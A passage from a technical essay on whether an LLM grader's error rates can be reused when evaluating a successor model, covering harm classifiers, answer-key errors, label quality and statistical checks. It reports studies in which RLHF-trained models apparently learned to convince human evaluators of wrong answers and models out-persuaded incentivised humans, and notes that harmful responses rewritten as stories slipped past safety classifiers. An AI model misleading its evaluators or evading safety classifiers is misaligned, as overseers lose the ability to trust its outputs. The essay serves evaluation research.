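| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Bullet points made almost no difference, but three of the four classifiers missed many more harmful responses when they were written as stories. LLaMA Guard's misses didn't increase, though its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points. The classifiers are also old now.

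A newer paper, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), found milder effects. Adding text that changed only the tone of a reply barely affected most graders, but one addition that also made a new claim caused GPT-4o-mini to miss 8% of harmful replies from some models and 39% from another. The same added text can therefore affect a grader's sensitivity more for one model's replies than for another's.

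*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why overall accuracy wouldn't reveal such a problem. In its example, two systems both produce harmful output half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but it reports a rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the grader's sensitivity is 0.76 on the first system and 0.90 on the second, with false-alarm rates of 0.16 and 0.30. If a lab corrected the second system's 60% with the first system's error rates, it would get 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw figure. Comparing J wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.60 for both systems.

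This example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real one. Both a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader frequently mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but they rarely made such mistakes on other models.

A developer can run into the same problem after changing a single model. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that moved a model from flat refusals towards discussing the topic. In some cases, LLaMA Guard then flagged more of its outputs as unsafe. The developers suspect that the classifier was reacting to the new style, but acknowledge that they can't rule out a real decline in safety without human labels. Adjusting for style might help if the old model sometimes wrote in the new style. If it only refused, the developers have no old responses in that style from which to measure the classifier's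 errors.

### Counting rare behaviours

When a lab looks for something rare, such as an agent deleting files without permission, nearly all the outputs are harmless and a tiny change in the false-alarm rate can swamp the result. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90. On the old model its specificity was 0.98, but on the successor it has slipped to 0.97. The share of the successor's outputs that it flags is

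0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0387.

Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.0387 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.021, so the lab reports a rate of 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If the specificity had instead improved to 0.99, the same correction would have given −0.1%, and the lab would have known something was wrong because a rate can't be negative.

Changes in sensitivity matter far less, because they affect only the 1% of outputs that show the behaviour. If specificity had stayed at 0.98 and sensitivity had fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, the corrected rate would be 0.8%.

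The correction would therefore be useful only if invariance held almost exactly, and even then it would be imprecise. If the lab estimated the old specificity from 200 harmless outputs, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate the lab is trying to measure.

Sampling each prompt many times increases the effect of false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss tests that count an attack as successful if any of several hundred responses to a prompt is harmful. If a prompt never produces a harmful response, a grader with a 2% false-alarm rate and independent mistakes would still flag at least one of 50 responses 64% of the time. At a 3% rate, it would do so 78% of the time. Two equally safe models could therefore appear to differ by 14 percentage points if the grader's false-alarm rate were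 2% on one and 3% on the other.

A better approach is for people to read everything the grader flags. In 10,000 of the successor's outputs from the example, the grader would flag about 387, of which 90 are real cases. Dividing the confirmed cases by the old sensitivity gives 90 / 0.90 = 100 cases, or 1%, the correct rate. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, so the lab only has to assume that sensitivity is stable. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.80, people would confirm 80 cases and the estimate would be 0.89%, a much smaller error than before.

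That sensitivity is hard to measure because 400 random outputs would contain only about four real cases. Labs can construct more, but constructed examples may be more blatant than real ones, like the plainly ill patients in early studies of medical tests. The grader would then look more sensitive than it is, and the estimated rate would be too low.

A very low count of flagged outputs limits how high the grader's false-alarm rate can be, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. For example, Zhang and Coston's grader flagged misleading claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses from newer models when the prompts explained the setting. Allowing for sampling error, its false-alarm rate on those responses was probably no more than about 0.5%. The lab can't tell from the count how many misleading claims the grader missed, and if one of the two flags was a false alarm, the number of correct detections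 would be half the count.

The table below gives the most plausible condition for each kind of evaluation. An asterisk marks a judgement that rests on argument alone.

| Kind of evaluation | Most plausible condition | Main threat | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | Conditional-error invariance | Answer format; incomplete or outdated references | Good for accuracy, thin for invariance |
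| Judging correctness without a reference | None that justifies reuse | Errors the grader shares or can't see | Good that error rates vary |
| Agent tasks, from the log | None that justifies reuse | Convincing failures; facts missing from the log | Good for coding, limited elsewhere |
| Agent tasks, from the final state | Conditional-error invariance* | Valid solutions that the check doesn't recognise* | None direct |
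| Preferring one response to another | Invariance after adjusting for features and difference in quality | Tastes outside the measured features | Moderate for ranks, weak for exact win rates |
| Classifying refusals | Invariance among responses of the same form* | Hedged answers and partial help | Moderate for the threat |
| Classifying harmful content | Invariance among responses of the same style* | Changes in tone or narrative | Moderate for the threat, mostly from rewritten responses |
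| Counting rare behaviours | Stable sensitivity, with people reading every flag* | A small rise in false alarms | The arithmetic is certain; no direct test of stable sensitivity |

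## Whether the human standard itself stays the same

Up to this point, the human label Z has served as the truth. Covariate shift, label shift and conditional-error invariance are all statements about Z, and so are a grader's sensitivity and specificity. But Z comes from a person with limited time, an answer key or a set of software tests, and any of these can be wrong. Let Z* be the ideal label, the one that careful experts with unlimited time would agree on, and θ* the ideal pass rate. The recorded pass rate θ depends on θ* through the same kind of straight line that connects the judged pass rate with θ:

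θ = s · θ* + f · (1 − θ*)

Here s is the chance that the labelling process passes a truly good output, and f is the chance that it passes a truly bad one. Even a perfect Rogan–Gladen correction recovers only θ. Both s and f can differ from one model to the next, as can the grader's own error rates.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. A model can win approval by being right or by being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people caught a model's mistakes before and after the model was trained this way. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it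 was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program the model had written and could run their own tests on it. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
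| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that both versions got wrong. The model's accuracy barely changed, and the evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Many of the programs the model produced after RLHF were wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

The question task shows how persuasion can break the covariate shift assumption. Each question had only two options, so two versions that both got it wrong had chosen the same option. If X is the question and the chosen option, the ideal label Z* is 0 for both versions, and the assumption holds for Z*. It fails for the labels people actually gave, because their chance of passing the same wrong option rose from 41% to 65%. Including the argument in X could restore the assumption, since the same readers would presumably react the same way to the same argument whoever wrote it. But the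 old labels cover almost none of the new arguments, and a lab that uses a few measured features instead is unlikely to have a measure of persuasiveness.

A later replication casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed both problems and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened inputs are common outside the largest labs, and that real evaluators can't check long articles either.

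Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. So the original result is still evidence that people's false acceptance rate can differ by 18 to 24 points between two versions of a model, but weak evidence that this happens with an ordinary successor. The general worry doesn't depend on RLHF. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more effectively than people with a financial incentive to persuade them, though most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers.

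### Raters who agree about something other than success

Labels can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The raters agreed closely, yet 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7) had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The panel must therefore have been satisfied with failed and successful conversations about equally often, so its ratings had a Youden index close to zero for detecting success.

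The raters were rating satisfaction, so their ratings weren't mistaken, but a lab could wrongly treat them as labels for success. Two language models reproduced the panel's ratings well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, so a grader could pass a check against human judgement and still not measure whether the agent did its job.

Such labels can also miss a change between models. When Bodhwani and colleagues degraded an agent, for example by limiting how much it could write, its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but satisfaction scores barely changed. A grader given the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better on a larger set of conversations, where 20% of those it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of the whole set.

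### Answer keys that are wrong where strong models are right

A persuasive answer can't change an answer key, but the key can contain mistakes that only a strong model exposes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics calculations. At first, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have made errors on several of them. The experts who had supplied those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra's answer was correct in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. An agent that couldn't do those calculations would have been marked wrong on them under either version of the key.

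An invented example shows what this does to a grader's apparent error rates. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and no model happens to give one of its wrong answers:

- The old model solves 50 questions, including 2 of those 10, so the key gives it 48.
- The successor solves 90, including 8 of those 10, so the key gives it 82.

Suppose that a grader without the key grades every answer correctly. Measured against the key, it seems to have passed 2 of the old model's 52 failures (4%) and 8 of the successor's 18 (44%). The grader has made no errors, but it looks far more lenient on the stronger model. Correcting the successor's score with the old error rates would give 0.896, almost exactly its ideal pass rate of 0.90. A lab that checked this estimate against the key would conclude that it was nearly eight points too high.

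Faulty answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. On three that draw on public exercises, they reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers or automatic graders that didn't recognise a correct answer.

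It is less clear that such errors penalise stronger models more. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the audit widened GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6 to 14 points. But the physicists had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed every time, so dropping the flawed ones favoured that model. CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, gives a fairer comparison because they kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after. All three leading models' scores rose by 26 to 32 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini hardly changed. These models are close in ability, so we can't infer from this result what would happen to a much weaker one.

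Audits like these can also overstate a model's accuracy if they review only the answers marked wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found annotator errors in a significant share of 46 disagreements between models and annotators, but warns that the annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them. Sometimes the model is at fault. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, three reviewers examined 127 apparent errors. By majority vote, they blamed the annotation in only 15.7% of cases, even though the sample deliberately included extra doubtful cases.

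### Software tests and disputed patches

The software tests behind the coding results reported earlier have known faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. The 138 problems weren't a random sample, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

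These faults affect models differently, depending on what each model has memorized. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the description, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such a test, while another model's equally good patch fails.

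Tests can also be too weak. In a later audit of a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests can accept an incomplete fix. A grader that correctly rejected such a fix would appear too harsh when compared with the tests.

These faults raise a serious objection to Li's finding that graders pass stronger agents' failed patches more often. Strong agents fail mostly on hard problems, where OpenAI found many flawed tests, so the graders may have been right to pass patches that the tests rejected. To check this, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 patches. Li gave it the issue, the project's own fix and the tests, but not the test results or the graders' verdicts.

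| Test result and graders' verdicts | Patches reviewed | Test result disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests, most graders accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed the tests, most graders rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, all graders rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, all graders accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

When the graders and the tests conflicted, the reviewer often sided with the graders, both on patches they had accepted despite failed tests and on patches they had rejected despite passed tests. But its disagreements with the tests over accepted failures showed no trend with the agents' success rates (rank correlation −0.003), which counts against the objection. Suppose a grader accepts 30% of a weak agent's failures and 60% of a strong one's, and 23.4% of the accepted patches from each agent are actually good. Reclassifying those patches lowers the two rates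 to about 25% and 53%, so the gap shrinks only from 30 points to 29. Li's own re-estimate, which allowed for both kinds of disagreement, lowered average false acceptance by 2 to 4 points and left its correlation with capability almost unchanged.

The reviewer in Li's check is a language model and may share the graders' blind spots, and Li sampled at most five accepted failures per agent. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, but no human labels exist yet. On SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4%, so a model may also miss some faulty tests. Li's result makes it unlikely that faulty tests explain most of the capability pattern, but it can't rule out a smaller contribution.

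### New labellers and new rubrics

A lab may also hire different labellers or rewrite its rubric between models. This is concept shift, and it can change a grader's measured error rates even if the grader and the mix of outputs stay the same. Suppose each model writes 40 clearly good outputs, 40 clearly bad ones and 20 borderline ones, and the grader fails only the clearly bad ones. If the old labellers also passed the borderline outputs, the grader's false-acceptance rate was zero. If the new labellers fail them, the grader wrongly accepts 20 of the 60 outputs labelled bad, a rate of 33%.

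Human judgments can change under the same written standard. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer when they had to supply a replacement for each label they rejected. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more, including labels that were already right. Preferences may be even less stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pairs of texts, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

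A lab can check whether the human standard has changed by having the new labellers re-mark a sample of the old outputs. This check can't show how people respond to whatever is newly persuasive in the successor's outputs, and neither can re-scoring a frozen set with the grader, because both use only old outputs.

### When fresh labels repeat the error

Labelling every successor's outputs is meant to avoid assumptions about the grader, but comparing the results across models still assumes that the labellers' error rates stay the same. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and hurried labellers pass 90% of right answers from both. If they pass 41% of the old model's wrong answers and 65% of the successor's, the recorded pass rate rises from 0.655 to 0.775, a gain of 12 points even though the models are equally accurate. Collecting more labels would make the lab more confident in this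 false gain without correcting it.

The same labels would mislead a lab about its graders. If a grader were always right, its sensitivity would seem to fall from 0.69 to 0.58, because it would fail more of the answers that the readers passed. A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the readers would seem perfect on both models, and the lab would conclude that it could safely reuse that grader's error rates.

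Better labels need more time or more evidence. In the passage task, the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. How the evidence is presented also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct was lowest when they saw arguments both for and against each answer. For the successor in this example, 100 careful labels would give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points, while hurried labels would leave the estimate more than 27 percentage points too high, however many were collected.

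## What it costs to check the assumption on a successor

Reusing a grader's error rates saves human labels, so checking whether those rates still hold is worthwhile only if the check needs fewer labels than the reuse saves. Some checks need no new labels, but they detect only certain failures. A few dozen labels can reveal a very large change in the grader's error rates, but detecting a moderate change takes so many that a lab could usually estimate the successor's pass rate from those labels alone.

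### Checks that need no new labels

The simplest check is whether the old error rates could produce the successor's judged pass rate. If those error rates still hold, the judged rate must lie between the grader's false-acceptance rate and its sensitivity, which are 0.20 and 0.90 in the running example. After allowing for sampling error, a judged rate outside that range refutes invariance. With 200 good outputs in the old validation set and 1,000 verdicts on the successor, a judged rate above the range would have to exceed about 0.94 to be convincing evidence that the error rates have changed.

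The width of this range is the Youden index, J, so the check is strictest for the worst graders. In Jiapeng Li's results, 75% of the corrected pass rates fell below 0 or above 1 on τ-bench's retail tasks, where the graders were very weak. On SWE-bench 35% did, and on AgentRewardBench, which had the best graders of the three, only 2.2% did. Yet reusing error rates made 58% of the comparisons on AgentRewardBench worse, so the check missed nearly all of the harm there. Among the SWE-bench comparisons that passed the check, the correction still multiplied the average error by about five.

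A lab can also compare features of the two models' outputs, such as length, format and vocabulary. A difference shows that the label shift assumption is false, but it may not affect the grader's verdicts, as with the successor that put every answer in bullet points. Similar features don't rule out a difference in something the lab didn't measure. The grader's written reasons can suggest what to measure. In the τ-bench case, a lab without labels could have compared GPT-6 Sol's reasons for its rejections and might have noticed that the grader cited one policy rule mainly when rejecting Claude's outputs. The lab would still have needed the human standard to decide whether those rejections were mistakes.

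Using several graders gives a stricter test. If each grader's old error rates still hold, their corrected estimates should agree. Suppose the running example's grader gives the successor a judged rate of 0.76, which corrects to 0.80. A second grader has an old sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.10, and it passes 60% of the same outputs. Its corrected estimate is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.67. If the gap is too large to be sampling noise, the error rates of at least one grader have changed, but the lab can't tell which one.

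This test fails when the graders share a bias. A lab would have seen GPT-6 Sol disagree with the other three graders on τ-bench's retail tasks. But on SWE-bench, the graders shared a leniency towards stronger agents. A majority vote there had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly more than the individual graders' average of 3.8, and its errors still differed detectably between versions in 11 of 20 pairs.

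### Why re-scoring old outputs can't reveal a changed model

The lab can also have the grader score the old validation set again, which requires only grader calls. In Yitao Li's alarm, the current grader scores one of the set's fixed outputs, called anchors, at regular intervals. The alarm compares the gap between that score and the output's human label with the average gap when monitoring began.

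Each comparison works like a small bet that the gap has changed, and the alarm sounds when the accumulated winnings pass a threshold. Yitao Li set the threshold so that an unchanged grader would trigger the alarm at most 10% of the time, however often the lab checks. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new score. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

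The alarm's power depends on how many anchors the lab keeps and how often the grader re-scores them. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs, it detected a real version change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five outputs, it detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Some variation in verdicts is normal even without a known change. When Jiapeng Li had three graders mark 100 old coding patches again, each grader changed its verdict on 9 to 14 of them.

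However, none of these checks can detect a changed model, because the anchors don't include the successor's outputs. Yitao Li proves this property because it keeps the alarm from flagging the grader when the product has gotten worse. In one set of simulations, the alarm flagged the grader in 2 of 60 runs when the product had declined, the same number as when nothing had changed.

The property that helps Yitao Li can keep a lab that wants to reuse error rates from noticing that they have changed. If the successor's wrong answers were more persuasive, the grader would pass more of them and the anchors would not change. The other part of Yitao Li's system monitors the product, but it assumes the main grader's scores are correct and raises an alarm only when they fall. Here they would rise, so neither part would detect the problem.

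Re-scoring the old outputs is still worthwhile, because a changed grader would make the old error rates wrong even for the old model. A lab could learn a little more from these outputs by rewriting them in the successor's style and checking whether the grader's verdicts change, much as Eiras and colleagues did with harmful responses. But this tests only the differences between the models that the lab knows how to imitate.

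### Comparing Youden indices

The direct check is to label some of the successor's outputs and measure the grader's error rates on them. Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in the Youden index,

ΔJ = J_new − J_old,

with a 95% interval. An interval that excludes zero is strong evidence against sharing error rates. The table shows how this worked in Fiedler's test of reusing Qwen's error rates on Gemma 3. Leads are Gemma's, in percentage points.

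| Subject | Grader | ΔJ (95% interval) | True lead | Corrected lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |

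The diagnostic gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where both intervals for ΔJ contain zero even though both corrected leads are negative and their intervals exclude the true value. Fiedler therefore treats an interval containing zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

An interval for the change in J can include both zero and changes large enough to matter. The first mathematics interval, for example, is compatible with no change and with a fall of 0.25. J can also stay the same while sensitivity and false acceptance change, so a lab should compare those two rates separately.

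Small samples make the first problem worse. Suppose a lab has the running example's 400 old labels and adds 100 labels on a successor with a true pass rate of 0.80. If false acceptance has risen from 0.20 to 0.40, J has fallen by 0.20. But the new sample contains only about 20 bad outputs, so the interval for ΔJ would include zero about three times in five.

Fiedler acknowledges that the labels needed for this check use up part of the saving from reuse, and suggests establishing that a grader's error rates are stable across a particular set of models, then sharing those rates in later evaluations. This helps if the lab keeps evaluating the same models, but the next release will be outside the set.

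### How many labels a check needs

We can calculate how many labels would reliably detect that doubling of false acceptance. Suppose the lab accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.20 to 0.40. If it knew the old rate exactly, the number of bad outputs it would need from the successor is

n = [1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)]² / (0.40 − 0.20)² ≈ 36.

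The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. In practice the old rate is also an estimate, which raises the number. The lab doesn't know in advance which outputs are bad, so it has to label a random sample and wait for them to turn up. If the successor fails 20% of the time, the costs are:

| Old false-acceptance rate | Bad outputs needed from the successor | Random outputs to label | 95% margin on the pass rate from those labels alone |
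|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 36 | 180 | ±6 points |
| Estimated from 200 old bad outputs | 47 | 235 | ±5 points |
| Estimated from 81 old bad outputs | 81 | 405 | ±4 points |

The problem for reuse, shown in the last column, is that the labels needed to detect a change in false acceptance would also give the pass rate directly, to within about the error that the change causes. If false acceptance has doubled, the excess passes make the reused estimate 5.7 points too high, and the 180 labels in the first row would give the pass rate to within about that margin without the grader. A smaller rise, to 0.30, would cause an error of 2.9 points, and detecting it would take about 685 labels even with the old rate known exactly. Those labels would give the pass rate to within 3 points.

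The check also takes more labels as models improve, because bad outputs become rarer. If only 5% of the successor's outputs are bad, finding 36 bad ones takes about 720 labels. A lab could find bad outputs faster by labelling only those that the grader failed, but to learn how many the grader missed, it has to label outputs that passed.

Sensitivity is easier to measure on a strong model, but changes in it also matter more. The 180 random outputs would include about 144 good ones. If sensitivity had fallen from 0.90 to 0.85, the lab would detect the change only about half the time, even though an estimate based on the reused error rates would be 5.7 points too low.

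A small check can still catch large changes in a grader's error rates. In Fiedler's biology test, the grader, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Suppose a lab had labelled enough of Gemma's answers to find 20 correct ones and had decided not to reuse the error rates if the grader failed three or more of them. The lab would have had about a 91% chance of catching the change, with almost no risk of a false alarm if the pass rate had still been 99%. Labelling twenty or thirty answers is therefore a reasonable precaution before any reuse, but passing such a check rules out only large changes.

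### A recheck on newer models

Zhang and Coston did this kind of recheck when they added newer models to their study of statistical code. They kept the same grader, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same rubric. An author had labelled 252 responses for the main validation on the first six models, and labelled another 171 for the newer models, about two thirds as many.

The new sample had three parts. The core sample of 105 responses covered every combination of five models, three subject areas and seven prompts, and was chosen before the grader's verdicts were seen. Another 45 responses were deliberately difficult cases. The last 21 were added because Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in the study after the other two parts had been collected.

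The grader agreed with the author on the main question, whether the code used an acceptable procedure, in 104 of 105 core responses, all 45 difficult cases and all 21 responses from Sonnet 5.5.

The result was less reassuring for a second question, whether each response accurately described its own code. The grader and the author agreed on 102 of 105 core responses, or 97%, but Cohen's kappa was zero because the grader passed every response, including the three that the author considered inaccurate. The grader's sensitivity and observed false-acceptance rate were both 1, so J was zero. With only three inaccurate responses, though, the true false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1. On some samples from the older models, kappa for this question had been above 0.8.

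A low kappa doesn't always mean that a grader has become worse. Agreement on whether a response acknowledged a particular statistical problem was 91% for the older Claude models in one subject area and 90% in the new core sample, but kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.53. Zhang and Coston attribute the low kappa to the fact that nearly all the newer responses acknowledged the problem, which made the labels uneven. They kept the grader after considering agreement, kappa, label frequencies and the individual disagreements together.

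This was a sensible way to decide whether the grader was still usable, but it couldn't test whether the old error rates could correct the new scores, because the newer models produced too few bad outputs. The missed inaccuracies also affect the earlier count of 2 misleading claims in 1,350 responses. If the grader missed inaccurate descriptions in 3% of those responses too, that would be about 39. Only those that also claimed to estimate the right quantity would count as misleading.

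### Auditing the comparison instead of the assumption

If a lab has to label the successor's outputs anyway, it can use the labels to estimate the improvement directly. Jiapeng Li recommends a paired audit. The lab chooses tasks at random, labels both versions' attempts at them, and combines those labels with the grader's verdicts on all the tasks, using tuned prediction-powered inference. If the old model's attempts at the chosen tasks are already labeled, only the successor's need new labels. Because the tasks are chosen at random, the labels correct for the grader's errors even if those errors differ between versions, so the lab doesn't need an invariance assumption.

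Jiapeng Li tested this by repeatedly drawing small audit samples from fully labeled benchmarks. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true difference on the benchmark's tasks, and interval widths are in percentage points.

| | AgentRewardBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, verdicts alone | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Coverage, tuned method, 20 tasks | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Coverage, tuned method, 80 tasks | 94.1% | 94.1% |
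| Coverage, tuned method, 160 tasks | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Width at 80 tasks, labels alone | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Width at 80 tasks, untuned method | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| Width at 80 tasks, tuned method | 13.8 | 14.2 |

On AgentRewardBench, the tuned intervals were reliable from about 40 tasks upwards, with 93.3% coverage at that size. But at 80 tasks, the grader narrowed the intervals by only 13% on AgentRewardBench and 5% on SWE-bench. Without tuning, using the grader's verdicts made the intervals wider than using the labels alone. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the grader's verdicts on the two versions differed didn't beat the tuned method.

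The saving is small partly because two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves less for the grader to detect. Jiapeng Li derives how much this matters when the error rates are the same for both versions and their results are equally variable. If "gain" means the proportional increase in the effective number of labels, then

gain for a comparison = gain for one pass rate × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e).

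Here r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and r_e is the correlation between the grader's errors on the two versions. If r is 0.6 and the errors are unrelated (r_e = 0), the grader helps only 40% as much with comparing the versions as with estimating a single pass rate. On SWE-bench, r was about 0.61. The best possible multiplier on the number of labels averaged 1.13 for a single pass rate and 1.08 for a comparison.

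The old kind of correction worked poorly even with audit data. On AgentRewardBench, Jiapeng Li divided the judged difference by a Youden index measured in the audit. The typical error stayed near six points however many tasks the audit included, while the tuned method's error fell to 1.8 points at 160 tasks. A single index for both versions can't remove the error that arises when the grader's error rates differ between them.

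An audit can also require more tasks than the benchmark contains. Suppose two versions' results differ on 25% of tasks and their pass rates differ by five percentage points. To detect the difference in pass rates within a pool of 300 tasks with 80% power, a lab would need labels for both versions on about 217 of them, or 202 with a grader as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. To draw a conclusion about future tasks beyond those 300, it would need labels on 778 tasks, or 613 with such a grader, so a 300-task benchmark would be too small either way.

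### Bounding the change in error rates

A lab can assume that the error rates have changed by no more than a stated amount, instead of testing whether they are identical. Suppose the successor's judged pass rate is 0.80, the sensitivity is still 0.90, and false acceptance is between 0.20 and 0.40. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true pass rate of 0.60/0.70 = 0.857 if false acceptance is 0.20, and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 if it is 0.40. The lab can then report that the true rate lies between 0.80 and 0.857, before allowing for sampling error. The range is narrow because few of this successor's outputs are bad.

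| Judged pass rate | Sensitivity | False acceptance | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.80 to 0.857 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.57 |

Allowing sensitivity to vary by five points in either direction more than triples the width of the range. The lab could still conclude that this successor is better than the old model, whose true pass rate was 0.50. Bounds are most useful when the improvement is large, and in the last row the lab couldn't tell whether the successor had improved or declined.

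A lab can also calculate how far the error rates would have to change to overturn its conclusion. With a judged rate of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the true pass rate is at least 0.75 unless false acceptance exceeds 0.50. A reader who thinks the grader can't have become that lenient can accept the conclusion without assuming that its error rates stayed the same.

Choosing the limits is difficult. Error rates on several earlier models are the obvious guide, but they are informative only for some graders. On AgentRewardBench, one GPT-4o evaluator passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5 mini, however, passed between 9.5% and 90% of failed coding patches, and limits that wide would rule out almost nothing. If a successor is stronger than every earlier model, the grader's error rate on it may also fall outside the earlier range.

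A more formal method also restricts the error rates to a range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of outputs that have both labels and verdicts with a large set that has only verdicts. They look for the pass rate and error rates that make all these data most probable, while keeping the error rates within set limits. Let n_zv be the number of labelled outputs with label z and verdict v, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of unlabelled outputs that the grader passed and failed. The quantity to maximise is

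n11 log(θq1) + n10 log(θ(1 − q1)) + n01 log((1 − θ)a) + n00 log((1 − θ)(1 − a)) + m1 log(p) + m0 log(1 − p),

where a is the false-acceptance rate and p = q1θ + a(1 − θ). The first four terms measure how well the values fit the labelled outputs, and the last two how well they fit the remaining verdicts.

Shen and colleagues usually set the limits from the labelled outputs, using the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability. For example, if the grader passed 6 of 20 bad outputs, the limits on false acceptance would be about 0.21 and 0.43. More labels give tighter limits. The limits keep the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates when labels are scarce, but they introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them.

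In the experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, roughly the same reduction as from adding 10% more labels. A version that sets separate limits depending on how confident the grader was about an output reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

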